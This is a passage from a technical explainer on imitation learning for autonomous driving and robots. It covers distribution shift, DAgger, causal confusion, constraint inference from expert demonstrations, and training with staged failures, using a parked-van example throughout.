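A policy can also get into unfamiliar situations through its own mistakes. This is the distribution shift described earlier, and *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed how much it can degrade performance.

Suppose a policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step when it is in situations that the expert visited. A trip has T steps, and each step that goes wrong costs 1. The chance that the first mistake happens at any particular step is at most ε. After a mistake, the policy may be somewhere the expert never went, so in the worst case every remaining step goes wrong too. A first mistake at step 1 can cost T, one at step 2 can cost T − 1, and so on. The expected cost is therefore at most

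ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

The maximum average number of bad steps grows with the square of the trip's length. With one mistake per 10,000 steps, a trip of 1,000 steps could average up to 50 bad steps, and a trip of 2,000 steps up to 200. If each mistake affected only the step where it happened, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The first policy trains on recordings of the expert. That policy then takes control, and the expert states what they would do in each situation it reaches. A new policy trains on all the data collected so far, and the process repeats. The training data gradually come to cover the situations that the learner's mistakes lead to.

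"A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning" tested DAgger on a kart-racing game with a track that floats in space. A policy trained only on a human player's laps kept falling off. Adding more laps didn't help, because they were all very similar and gave little information about how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the policy stopped falling off after 15 rounds of training, each of which added about one lap of data.

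Something similar happened in a Mario game, where the expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. The policy that copied it often got stuck right up against one, where it had no example to follow. DAgger collected the expert's choice of action in those positions, and the policy learned to get free.

### When a mistake can't be undone

DAgger's guarantee depends on u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterward. The policy's expected extra cost is roughly uTε, where ε is now the error rate in situations the learner itself reaches. If the expert can always repair a mistake within about ten steps, u is about 10 however long the trip is, and the extra cost grows in proportion to T. If a mistake can ruin the rest of the trip, u grows with T, and the extra cost again grows with T².

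In the kart game, falling was a temporary setback because the game put the kart back in the middle of the track. Cohen and colleagues point out that earlier theory generally assumed a world that restarts. But robots don't always get a fresh start. Gao and colleagues note that a failure may damage an object or leave the robot unable to continue its original plan.

The parked van example involves both recoverable and unrecoverable mistakes. A policy still driving at 13 m/s some way before the van has made a recoverable mistake, because an expert could brake in time to pass at 9 m/s. DAgger can teach that correction, which the original log lacked. Once a child steps out 12 m ahead of a car still going 13 m/s, no correction from the expert can help, because braking no longer prevents a collision.

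DAgger also doesn't make the child appear, because it gathers situations that the learner's actions bring about, and the learner's speed doesn't affect whether somebody is standing behind a van. Collecting the data on real roads would mean letting a half-trained policy drive past vans too fast, so researchers need a safer way to produce such situations.

### Newer theory: better for clicks, worse for steering

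The squared growth is a worst case, and more recent work shows that behavior cloning can avoid it. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analyzed the probability that the expert and the learner disagree at least once during a trip. Both follow the same route until they first disagree, so this probability is the same whichever of them is in control. Recordings of the expert can therefore be used to estimate it directly, and the analysis doesn't need to add a further penalty for each step after the learner strays.

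For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, their result is

extra cost ≤ 8R × ln(2N/δ)/n

Here R is the largest total penalty a trip can incur, N is the number of candidate policies, n is the number of recorded trips and δ is the chance that the limit fails. Trip length affects the limit only through R. If a crash has a penalty of 1 and nothing else is penalized, R is 1 for trips of any length, so longer trips need no more recordings than shorter ones.

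The result still gives weak protection against rare disasters, because it limits the difference between the learner's and the expert's crash rates instead of their ratio. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 trips and δ = 1%, the learner's crash rate could be up to 1.5 percentage points above the expert's. Guaranteeing a difference of at most one in a million would take about 153 million trips.

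The result also requires that one of the candidate policies matches the expert and that the policy shares its parameters across steps, as most networks do. Foster and colleagues prove that, even under these conditions, there are some sets of candidate policies for which consulting the expert during training can't improve on cloning. If no candidate matches the expert, the length of the trip can matter again. In their experiments, the learner had the same network design as the expert, which isn't possible with a human driver. Errors did not grow with the length of the task for a simulated walking figure or an Atari game, but they did grow in a task that involved closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences required a more complex expert.

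One of their exceptions bears directly on avoided dangers. They construct a problem in which one state would immediately reveal which of two policies the expert is following. Because the expert never goes there, neither more recordings nor standard DAgger helps. A learner that deliberately visits the state identifies the policy very quickly. They acknowledge that the example is artificial, but it proves that the most informative state can be one the expert always avoids.

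The argument about the first disagreement works when the learner can match the expert's action exactly, such as when the action is clicking a button or choosing a word. But a learner that chooses a steering angle will almost always be slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task. If each step multiplied an error by 1.1, a deviation of 1 mm would reach 12 cm after 50 steps and almost 14 m after 100.

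Copying a safe expert can produce an unsafe policy even in a system where disturbances naturally die out. The proof uses two systems whose expert recordings are too similar to tell apart. Each expert's corrections keep its own system steady but destabilize the other. Doing nothing would be stable in both, but the learner has to act like the expert, and in one of the two systems its corrections make matters worse. In a simulation of such a system, applying no control eventually worked better than any of the learned policies.

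These are worst cases, and the proof does not show that ordinary cars behave this way. Simchowitz and colleagues prove a stronger result for systems in which disturbances can grow by themselves. In such systems, there are some tasks on which every method that uses only the expert's recordings fails.

One way to reduce the problem in stable systems is to have the policy output several actions at a time and carry them out before observing again. In the simulation, committing to groups of four or eight actions reduced the errors. But at ten actions a second, eight actions take 0.8 seconds, during which a car going 9 m/s travels 7.2 m. A car that couldn't interrupt the sequence would be slower to react to a child. Another way is to collect expert data from a wider range of situations, which fits the earlier finding that deliberately disturbing the expert gives a learner useful corrections to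 copy.

### The brake light

A learner can rely on the wrong cue even when the right one is in its data. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example, a hypothetical policy that sees both the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well, so the policy learns to brake when the light is on. A second policy, trained with the dashboard covered, has to rely on seeing the pedestrian in the road instead. Both do well in training, but only the second drives well.

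This mistake is called *causal confusion*, because the policy treats an effect of the expert's action as its cause. It may barely reduce accuracy in tests on recorded data. Suppose an hour of driving contains ten periods of braking, each lasting four seconds, and the data hold ten frames a second. A policy that copied the light would be wrong in the first frame of each period, when the light was still off, and in the first frame after each period, when it was still on. With 20 errors in 36,000 frames, the policy would be 99.94% accurate on the recorded data, but it would never start to brake on the road.

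The confusion is harmless while the expert is pressing the pedal. It becomes dangerous when the policy takes over, because the light then depends on the policy's own actions. Causal confusion therefore comes from choosing the wrong cue, and distribution shift exposes it.

de Haan and colleagues found the effect in simple games by adding the player's previous action to the screen. The extra information made the policy better at predicting held-out recordings of Pong but worse at playing it. They also cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the world of the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, where some policies could see the car's recent path:

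| | With recent path | Without recent path |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out data | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The collision counts varied widely, so the size of that difference is uncertain, but the policy that predicted the expert better clearly did not drive better.

More recordings sometimes help because they contain more frames in which the driver starts to brake while the light is still off, which is evidence that the driver is reacting to the pedestrian. In the games, some of the confused policies caught up with the unconfused ones when they had many more demonstrations, but some never did. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a harder case in robotics, in which copying an input reproduces part of the target exactly. No frame contradicts that shortcut, so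 more data can't remove it. The paper calls the problem a "standing hazard" and notes that researchers have needed a different fix for each instance.

De Haan and colleagues looked for the real cue by training a single network that could work with any combination of its inputs hidden. They then compared the combinations, either by asking the expert about situations where the resulting policies disagreed or by running the policies to see which earned the most reward. On two simple control tasks, this took far fewer questions to the expert than DAgger. On the Atari games, only running the policies worked.

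In the parked van example, asking the expert would probably work better than trying a policy and observing the reward. A policy that slows only on narrow roads would nearly always go well because children seldom step out, so the learner would rarely discover the mistake from the reward. With one answer, the expert could tell the learner whether to slow for a van on a wide road.

### Cues that only the expert had

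A learner can match the recordings perfectly and still be unsafe if its inputs leave out the cue the expert reacted to. Suppose one parked van in 100 has a child behind it. The driver always spots the child's feet under the van and slows down, but holds speed at the other 99 vans. The learner's camera can't see the feet, so its inputs are the same for all 100 vans. Even if it slows at one van in 100, as the driver does, it will usually pass the child without slowing.

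The policy with the lowest possible loss slows for one van in 100, chosen at random. It chooses each action as often as the driver does, but it slows for only one child in 100, while the driver slows for every child. This is why the argument for exact copying had to assume that the policy and the driver have the same information.

*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats the hazard that made an expert brake as a *hidden confounder*, an unrecorded cause that affects both the action and something else in the data. The brake light example also fits this description, but the camera may show the pedestrian in that case. In the hidden feet example, the learner cannot recover the cue by choosing which of its inputs to use.

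DAgger doesn't solve this problem either, because the expert keeps answering with information that the learner lacks. The driver would still say "hold speed" at 99 vans out of 100. The Mario expert had a similar advantage, since it could read the game's internal state and simulate the future, but the policy trained with DAgger still covered an average of about 3,000 units in stages roughly 4,250 units long. Hidden information therefore doesn't always prevent useful learning.

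Withholding the cue from the expert, the remedy mentioned earlier, could help more. A driver who couldn't see under the vans might slow for all of them. Copying that driver would be safer, even though a driver who can see under the vans drives better. The policy would lose a little time at 99 vans because it lacks the sensor.

### What more recordings would fix

Collecting more of the same demonstrations is often the easiest response to a failure, but it works for only some of these problems.

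| Why the policy fails | Would more of the same recordings help? |
|---|---|
| It has seen too few examples of a rare situation | Yes, but slowly: a 95% chance of just one example of a one-in-a-million situation takes about three million trips |
| It relies on a shortcut that a few frames contradict | Sometimes, if training gives those frames enough influence |
| It relies on a shortcut that every frame supports | No; someone has to separate the two cues or remove the misleading one |
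| It can't recover from its own mistakes | Very little, if the expert rarely makes such mistakes |
| Its sensors miss a cue that the expert used | No; it needs another sensor or an expert who works without the cue |
| The expert's own driving is too risky | No; it would copy the risk more accurately |

More recordings also won't show what happens after an action the expert doesn't take, such as passing the van at 13 m/s. The policy may never need that evidence if it reliably copies the expert's slower speed, but it does need it when it must choose between actions and can't predict what the expert would do.

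## Can dangers be inferred from what experts never do?

Behavior cloning learns only from the actions that experts took, but the actions they didn't take can also be informative. If a shortcut would get experts to their destination sooner and none of them uses it, something may be wrong with the shortcut. *Constraint inference* uses this kind of avoidance to estimate which states or actions are forbidden. It works best when experts clearly gave something up to avoid a danger. It also depends on knowing what the experts wanted, and it doesn't reveal what the danger was.

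*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with two bridges. The lower bridge is the quicker way to the goal but has a lion on it, so an expert who knows this takes the upper one. A program that learns to reach the goal quickly in a simulator without the lion would choose the lower bridge. If it also had the expert's route, it could infer that it should avoid the lower bridge, but not why.

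The parked van is a similar case. Slowing from 13 m/s to 9 m/s delays the driver by a second, and a driver who cared only about time wouldn't do it. Behavior cloning just copies the dip in speed, while constraint inference treats it as evidence that holding 13 m/s has a drawback.

In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) developed an early version of the method. They generated trajectories that would have scored better than the expert's, assumed these were unsafe, and searched for a forbidden region that would rule them out without ruling out any demonstration. Many regions can meet that requirement, so researchers also needed a way to rank them.

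### How a missing action becomes evidence

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) ranks constraints by how much each would raise the probability of the demonstrations. The method starts with a known *reward* (a numerical score for each trajectory, such as minus the distance traveled) and a model of the world that lacks the unknown constraints.

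The method assumes that experts tend to choose trajectories with higher rewards, but not always the best one. The probability of a trajectory ξ is

P(ξ) = e^R(ξ) / Z

Here R(ξ) is the trajectory's total reward, and Z is the sum of e^R over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each extra point of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. If a shortcut scores one point more than each of the six other routes, experts would take it about 31% of the time (2.7/(2.7 + 6)).

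Forbidding the shortcut removes it from Z, which makes every other route more likely. If unconstrained experts would use the shortcut with probability p, the probability of each remaining route rises by a factor of 1/(1 − p). For n independent demonstrations that all avoid the shortcut, the evidence in favor of the constraint is therefore

likelihood ratio = 1/(1 − p)ⁿ

| How often unconstrained experts would use the shortcut | Ratio after 10 demonstrations | Demonstrations needed for a ratio of 35 |
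|---|---|---|
| 30% | 35 | 10 |
| 5% | 1.7 | 70 |
| 0.1% | 1.01 | About 3,600 |

In the first row, ten trips without the shortcut favor the constraint by about 35 to 1. In the last row, they provide almost no evidence, because the shortcut would be unlikely to appear in ten trips even without the constraint.

A ratio of 35 to 1 makes it likely that the shortcut is forbidden only if forbidden shortcuts are common enough to begin with. Scobee and Sastry treat all candidate constraints as equally plausible at the start. If only one shortcut in 100 were forbidden, the same evidence would raise the probability that this one is forbidden from 1% to about 26%.

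The final step is a search over candidate constraints, each of which forbids a single state, action or feature of the environment. The algorithm discards any candidate that a demonstration violates, then adds the one that rules out the most probability. It recalculates the probabilities and repeats until another constraint would barely improve the match with the demonstrations. Adding constraints one at a time may miss the best combination, but Scobee and Sastry prove that the chosen set rules out at least 63% as much probability as the best set of the same size.

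In a test with 100 simulated demonstrations on a 9-by-9 grid, the agent had to get from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. The search found forbidden states, actions and features, but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. Agents heading right would almost never make that move anyway, so its absence was little evidence of a ban. Missing such a ban is often harmless, because a learner with the same goal has little reason to make the move either, but it could matter if the learner later had to go somewhere else.

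They also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle, and estimated the reward from recordings of people crossing the same space without it. The algorithm correctly inferred that something was in the middle of the floor, although it also marked three clear squares. Recording the same task without the hazard is a useful precaution because it shows what people would do if the hazard weren't there. For the van, researchers could compare drives down the same street on days when nobody had parked there.

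### From grids to robots and highways

A robot has too many possible positions and speeds for an algorithm to check them all, as it could check every square and move on a small grid, so Anwar and colleagues trained a network to estimate whether each action is allowed in each state. Their method, *inverse constrained reinforcement learning*, alternates between two steps. First, a policy learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible while avoiding what the network currently estimates is not allowed. Then the network learns to tell the policy's behavior from the expert's, lowering its estimates for what only the policy does.

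In the bridge example, the policy would start by taking the lower bridge. The network would then learn to forbid that bridge because the expert never uses it, and the policy would have to find another route. This cycle repeats until the policy behaves like the expert. The method requires somewhere to practice, usually a simulator, but not equations for how the world works.

Anwar and colleagues tried this on two simulated robots, the half-cheetah and the ant, that earned reward for the distance they covered. Moving backward was easier than moving forward, but a constraint forbade going back beyond a certain line. The learned policies stayed within that limit and earned about as much reward as the expert.

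The researchers then applied the constraint learned with the ant to a different robot and to an ant with two disabled legs. Both did as well as an expert. Constraints from two simpler methods also prevented violations, but robots trained with them earned less reward than robots trained without constraints, apparently because the constraints forbade too much. Counting violations alone would have made these methods look successful, since a robot that hardly moves rarely violates a constraint.

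*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) compared several methods on five robot tasks and two highway tasks. The methods included Anwar and colleagues' approach, which infers a single constraint, and the paper's own method, which estimates a range of plausible constraints and tends to be more cautious when the demonstrations leave the constraint uncertain.

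| Share of test runs that violated the true constraint | Single constraint | Range of constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 40% | 0% |
| Ant | 0% | 2% |
| Pendulum | 73% | 39% |
| Walker | 19% | 7% |
| Swimmer | 88% | 59% |
| Highway, speed below 40 m/s | 31% | 24% |
| Highway, at least 20 m from other cars | 41% | 31% |

Allowing for uncertainty helped on most tasks, but even the better method got too close to another car in almost a third of its drives. Another method reduced this to 19%, but its average reward on that task was −17.0, compared with 4.6 for the method that used a range of constraints.

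The highway tests don't show whether an algorithm can infer the precautions of human drivers, because the demonstrations came from a program trained to obey the two constraints. Only the surrounding traffic came from recordings of German highways. The researchers used a program because nobody knows exactly which constraints human drivers follow, so there would be no correct answer to check the inferred constraints against. Keeping a fixed distance from other cars is also a much simpler rule than one about what a parked van might hide.

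Real demonstrations also contain mistakes. In Scobee and Sastry's method, a single violation rules out a constraint, so one careless driver passing the van at 13 m/s could rule out a speed limit even if thousands of others slowed down. When Liu, Luo and colleagues included violations in 20%, 50% or 80% of the half-cheetah demonstrations, the learned policies violated the constraint more often as the share rose. The approach that infers a single constraint performed best, but even its performance fell sharply at 80%.

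### Other explanations for the same behavior

Forbidding everything the experts never did fits the demonstrations better than any narrower rule, because each extra ban shifts probability onto the behavior they showed. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that their search would always arrive at this blanket ban if it could choose any set of states and actions to forbid.

On the road, this rule would be too broad. It would forbid streets that drivers had no reason to use, which would be inefficient. It could also forbid emergency braking if none of the recorded drives included any, which would be dangerous. A car that followed the rule would pass the van slowly but might not brake hard enough if a child stepped out.

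It can also be hard to tell whether experts dislike an option or consider it forbidden. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* with an example of two routes. The shorter route earns 10 points and the longer one 9, but experts always take the longer one. Either a ban on the shorter route or a penalty of, say, 1.5 points for taking it would explain this.

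| | Shorter route with a 1.5-point penalty | Longer route | Choice under the penalty | Choice under the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | 8.5 | 9 | Longer | Longer |
| New task, with a slower long route | 8.5 | 8 | Shorter | Longer |

A ban on the shorter route and a penalty for taking it could both explain why an expert takes the longer one. They lead to the same choice in the original task, but to different choices when the longer route gets worse. Only the ban then keeps the traveler safe if there is a lion on the shorter route, though the penalty is a better guide if that route is merely bumpy.

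Slowing for a van seems to fall between the two. The driver gives up a second to reduce a small risk, and might accept slightly more risk when braking would endanger a cyclist close behind. An absolute ban on passing at more than 9 m/s doesn't allow that trade-off. A penalty does, but it has to be large enough that the car won't speed past just because it is running late.

Constraint inference can also go wrong if the reward leaves out something the experts care about. Suppose drivers avoid a shortcut because it is full of potholes, and would use it only 1% of the time even if it were allowed. Ten trips without it should favor a ban by only 1.1 to 1. But if the reward counts only travel time and implies that drivers would use the shortcut 30% of the time, the same ten trips favor a ban by 35 to 1. More demonstrations would push the odds further toward the wrong explanation.

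The algorithm also assumes that experts choose among all the routes in its model, although the fire officers in Klein and colleagues' study usually considered only one option. In the overpass rescue, an algorithm that rated the rope above the ladder belt could infer that the rope was forbidden, when the officer just hadn't thought of it.

Hidden cues cause the opposite error. In the earlier example of the child's feet, the driver held speed past 99 of 100 vans. If the recordings don't show the feet, those 99 passes are evidence that holding speed is allowed. Scobee and Sastry's method would reject a rule that drivers must slow for vans, even though this driver never endangered a child.

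### Using several tasks and preferring smaller rules

Demonstrations with different goals can help distinguish a forbidden place from one that was just out of the way. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, give the example of a kitchen robot, which shouldn't break plates whether it is making toast or washing dishes. Their method uses a separate reward for each task but infers one constraint that applies to all of them.

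If drivers going to ten different places all avoid a street that would save most of them time, there is probably something wrong with it. If even one of them uses it safely, the street probably shouldn't be ruled out completely. More trips to the same destination provide much less evidence about whether to avoid the street.

The researchers tested the method in a simulated maze where a robot could pass through the walls but incurred a penalty for doing so. The algorithm had to infer the walls from the routes of experts who went around them. With demonstrations from one task, it inferred walls that did not exist and would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning a separate constraint for each task and then combining them also failed. When the algorithm learned one constraint from all ten tasks together, it roughly recovered the maze.

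Kim and colleagues also prove that the exact constraint can be recovered under certain very demanding conditions. The proof requires as many suitably different expert policies as there are combinations of state and action, which is 648 policies for a 9-by-9 grid with eight possible moves. The constraint must also prevent each expert from earning more reward.

The researchers argue that learners don't usually need to know the exact constraint, only how it applies in places where their goals might take them. They prove that with enough tasks, a learner will on average be almost as safe as the expert on new tasks of the same kind. This is a more realistic aim, but a learner that is safe on average could still behave very dangerously on a rare task.

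Another remedy is to penalize broad constraints. Anwar and colleagues add a training term that favors allowing actions, so the network forbids something only when this helps explain the demonstrations. In Scobee and Sastry's setting, a penalty could require each new constraint to raise the logarithm of the likelihood by at least 3. After ten demonstrations, banning the shortcut that experts would otherwise use 30% of the time raises it by 3.57, which is enough, while banning the one they would use 0.1% of the time raises it by only 0.01.

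The penalty makes the learner treat the second shortcut as allowed when the evidence is weak, but it adds no information about that shortcut. This default is reasonable for a route planner choosing between ordinary streets. Near a school, it might be safer to treat unfamiliar actions as forbidden until somebody has checked them, with an exception for emergency braking.

Some recent work tries to reduce the information that researchers have to supply. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) drops the assumptions that the reward is fully known and that all experts want the same thing. Its algorithm groups demonstrations by the preferences they seem to reflect, while inferring constraints that all the experts share. If drivers in a hurry and drivers who want a smooth ride both avoid a street, personal taste becomes a less likely explanation. But this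 wouldn't distinguish a constraint from a dislike that every driver shares.

Inferring constraints can require many demonstrations. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) addresses this with an algorithm that selects informative demonstrations to request and needs no unsafe examples. For a driving system, one useful request would be the earlier example of a van on a wide road.

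An inferred constraint can also become part of a safety system. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses Kim and colleagues' approach to train a *control barrier function*, which a controller can use to keep a system within a safe region. If the inferred constraint misses a danger or rules out safe states, that error would carry over into the controller.

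### Generating the alternatives from safe recordings

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning usually involves practice, during which the learner may break the rule it is trying to discover. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) avoids this by training a world model on safe demonstrations.

Their algorithm randomly changes the expert's actions in a short stretch of a demonstration. The world model predicts the result of each altered version, and the algorithm compares that version's reward with the original's. It also adds an estimate of the reward still to come, so that a version doesn't look better just because it gains a little now and ends in a bad position. If an altered version seems better than what the expert did, the algorithm treats it as probably forbidden.

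Under ideal conditions, where the expert took the best allowed trajectory and the predictions are correct, any alternative with a higher reward must break a constraint somewhere. The comparison doesn't show at which step this happens, so the training raises the average forbidden score across the whole altered stretch. The training also uses the demonstrations more directly, since a constraint may be in the way wherever a small change would increase the reward and the expert didn't make it.

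In the van example, the algorithm could generate a pass at 13 m/s, predict that it would save a second, and mark it as suspicious. The world model wouldn't need training examples with a child in them, because it only has to predict the time saved. But the algorithm would mark faster cornering in the same way if the reward left out the passengers' comfort.

Zhang, Chou and Chiu tested how well the method recovered obstacles in four simulated mazes. They measured the overlap between the inferred and true forbidden areas on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The new method averaged 0.71. The main existing method for learning without further practice averaged 0.43, although it also had recordings that could include violations.

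When its routes were planned with the inferred maps, the simulated vehicle spent 4% to 9% of its time in forbidden areas, compared with 14% to 21% for the existing method. Some of that time came from the vehicle cutting corners, since it spent up to 6% of its time in forbidden areas even with the true map. On five robot tasks, the new method reduced violations by 35% to 97%.

These are large improvements, but the method still requires a known reward. The predictions are also least certain for actions unlike those in the demonstrations. Staying close to the expert's behavior makes the predictions more reliable, but the algorithm may then never consider a very different action that is also dangerous.

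### Learning caution without naming the rule

*Learning to Maintain Safety Through Expert Demonstrations in Settings with Unknown Constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) introduces SafeQIL, an algorithm that makes a learner cautious in states that don't resemble the demonstrations, instead of trying to recover the constraint.

They designed it partly to avoid a problem with some earlier methods, which score a whole trajectory by multiplying together the probabilities that each step is allowed. A trajectory of 100 steps that are each 99% likely to be allowed then scores only 37%. One doubtful step can also sharply lower the score of an otherwise good trajectory, which gives the learner little reason to return to safety afterward.

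SafeQIL evaluates each step separately, using a network that estimates the probability that the current state came from the demonstrations. The learner mostly pursues the ordinary task reward when the state looks familiar, but a penalty equal to the logarithm of that probability largely replaces the reward when it doesn't. The penalty is 0.1 points at a probability of 0.9 and 2.3 points at 0.1. Training also discourages the learner from assigning a higher value to an unfamiliar state than to a matching state from the demonstrations. A learner that has strayed can therefore still benefit from returning to familiar states.

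The researchers recorded 40 human demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks, and none of the demonstrations incurred any safety cost. They compared SafeQIL with several other methods, including a learner with no constraints and a method by Liu, Luo and colleagues that uses a range of constraints.

| Reward / safety cost | Human | No constraints | Range of constraints | SafeQIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
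| Reaching a goal | 11.4 / 0 | 27.5 / 49.2 | 21.9 / 63.0 | 5.3 / 34.2 |
| Moving in a circle | 24.3 / 0 | 58.8 / 392.2 | 26.3 / 5.5 | 27.1 / 29.3 |
| Pressing buttons | 14.1 / 0 | 19.5 / 299.3 | −14.1 / 34.7 | −3.8 / 70.1 |
| Pushing an object | 7.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 245.4 | −9.1 / 55.8 | −0.6 / 57.2 |

SafeQIL's safety costs were 30% to 92% lower than those of the learner without constraints. But it didn't match the humans' safety on any task, and its rewards were negative on two of them. The button results varied widely between training runs.

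According to the paper's conclusion, SafeQIL consistently reduced safety costs compared with methods that infer constraints. The paper's results don't support this, because the method that uses a range of constraints had lower average costs on three of the four tasks. SafeQIL's advantage on the button and pushing tasks was a smaller loss of reward.

It is also unclear how much the limit on the value of unfamiliar states contributes. When Papadopoulos and Vouros removed it on the goal task, the average safety cost fell from 34.2 to 29.0, although the results became more variable. Each version had only three training runs, so the comparison isn't good evidence that the limit itself prevents violations.

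SafeQIL doesn't have to choose between possible constraints, but it relies on unfamiliarity as a sign of danger. It would treat a quiet street as suspect if no driver happened to use it, and it might miss the danger on a familiar-looking street where a child is hidden behind a van. The method also needs a known task reward and a place to practice, and the learner can cause harm there before it becomes cautious.

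### A warning with no explanation

Even a correctly inferred constraint doesn't identify the harm it prevents. A traveler who has learned to avoid the lower bridge doesn't know whether the problem is a lion or a rotten plank. Following this rule keeps the traveler safe as long as the danger stays at the lower bridge, but it doesn't help the traveler decide whether to cross after the lion has moved to the upper one.

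A driving system that infers a limit of 9 m/s beside parked vans has the same problem. It has no particular reason to slow down for a hedge or to ignore a low trailer. The constraint doesn't show how serious the danger is either, since drivers might avoid scraping a mirror as reliably as they avoid hitting a person.

Constraint inference may therefore be more useful for finding dangers to investigate than for writing a car's rules. An algorithm could search thousands of hours of recordings for places where drivers repeatedly give up time for no visible reason. Researchers could then investigate those places with the interviews and simulations described earlier.

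## How can failures be added to training data without causing harm?

Unlike an inferred constraint, training data that include failures can show what harm an action would cause. Letting cars crash on real roads would injure people, so engineers usually use *staged failures*, produced on purpose and mostly in simulation, to record the causes and consequences. Engineers also have to keep the policy from learning to repeat the mistakes.

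### Early synthetic mistakes

ALVINN was a neural network that steered a converted Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University around 1990. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes how it learned to drive in under five minutes by watching a human. To teach it to recover from drifting without including crashes in the training data, the software shifted the camera images sideways and paired each one with the steering that would bring the van back.

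Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) added synthetic collisions to the training data for *ChauffeurNet*, a driving network for Waymo. The network learned from about 60 days of expert driving. When it only copied that driving, it sometimes got stuck behind a vehicle parked on a narrow street, or hit it. The researchers took recorded drives, moved the car midway through by up to half a meter in each direction, turned it by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path through the new position. Some of the altered paths ran off the road or into other vehicles.

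Copying such a path would teach the network to crash, so the altered drives counted a tenth as much as real ones. The researchers also penalized any predicted position that overlapped another road user or left the road. For a random half of the examples, they switched off the part of the loss that rewards copying, so the penalties became the main training signal.

The researchers tested several versions of the network in simulation to see what each change contributed. In 20 approaches to a parked car, every version that always rewarded copying hit the car about half the time, even with the altered drives and the penalties. The complete version hit it in 10% of approaches. When the car started off-center before a curve, the version trained only to copy never recovered, while the complete version always did. But the complete version was sometimes too aggressive, and it twice grazed the edge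 of the road while trying to pass a slow car.

The penalties teach the car not to hit a parked van, but they don't discourage it from passing the van at 13 m/s, because the recorded scene contains no child for the car to hit.

### Pushing the expert toward danger

Another approach is to interfere with the controls while an expert is driving. *SAFE-GIL* (Ciftci, Chiu and colleagues, 2024) pushes the robot toward danger by adding a disturbance to each of the expert's commands, and the expert has to correct for it. The training data store the expert's command without the disturbance, so the learner copies only the correction.

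The method uses reachability analysis to choose the disturbance. For each state, this analysis calculates how close the robot would get to a failure if it took the best possible avoiding action against the worst possible disturbance. The method then pushes the robot toward states where that distance is smaller, varying the strength of the push at random up to a chosen limit.

Raising the limit on the pushes made a simulated wheeled robot safer. It crashed in 19% of its runs after training with pushes of up to 20% of its steering range, and in 7% with pushes of up to 60%. But with the higher limit, its crash-free runs scored about 6% worse on the expert's own measure, which includes distance from the goal and control effort. Training with random disturbances didn't make the robot safer than ordinary behavior cloning did, so the benefit seems to come from aiming the pushes at danger.

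The researchers also had a person fly a small drone between obstacles. A policy cloned from ordinary flights crashed in 11 of 20 tests, while one trained with the disturbances never crashed. Twenty flights without a crash are still compatible with a true crash rate of up to 14%.

Such data show how an expert escapes danger, but not what happens when the escape fails. The expert also needs room to recover. A driver who reacts in 0.5 s and brakes at 7 m/s² needs 12.8 m to slow from 13 m/s to 9 m/s, so a disturbance that held the car at 13 m/s would have to end at least 12.8 m before the parked van.

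SAFE-GIL also needs a list of failure states. The list could include hitting the van, but it would include hitting a hidden child only if an engineer had thought of that possibility and chosen the child's location.

### Takeovers and near misses

Companies testing self-driving cars can collect failures on real roads when a safety driver takes over. In *SAFER*, Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026) mention recorded takeovers as one way researchers already widen the data for imitation learning. A recorded takeover shows a situation the system's own driving led to, followed by a human correction like those DAgger collects.

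Because of the takeover, engineers also can't see what would have happened without it, so they can't be sure it was necessary. They can rerun the scene in a simulator without the takeover, but the result depends on how the simulated road users behave.

The absence of a takeover can also be misleading. If the car passes the van at 13 m/s and nobody steps out, the safety driver may see no reason to intervene. If the lack of a takeover were counted as approval in training, the car would learn that 13 m/s is fine.

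A near miss is more informative because the danger appears in the data. If a child runs out and the car stops in time, the log records where the child came from and how much room was left. Engineers can then calculate what would have happened at a higher speed. But near misses are rare, and a search for hard braking would miss many of the careful drivers. Suppose a child appears 20 m ahead and the driver takes 0.5 s to react. A driver going 9 m/s can stop by braking at only 2.6 m/s², while one going 13 m/s has to brake at 6.3 m/s². The search might find only the faster driver, although the slower one is the better example to copy.

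### Labeling drives that nobody took

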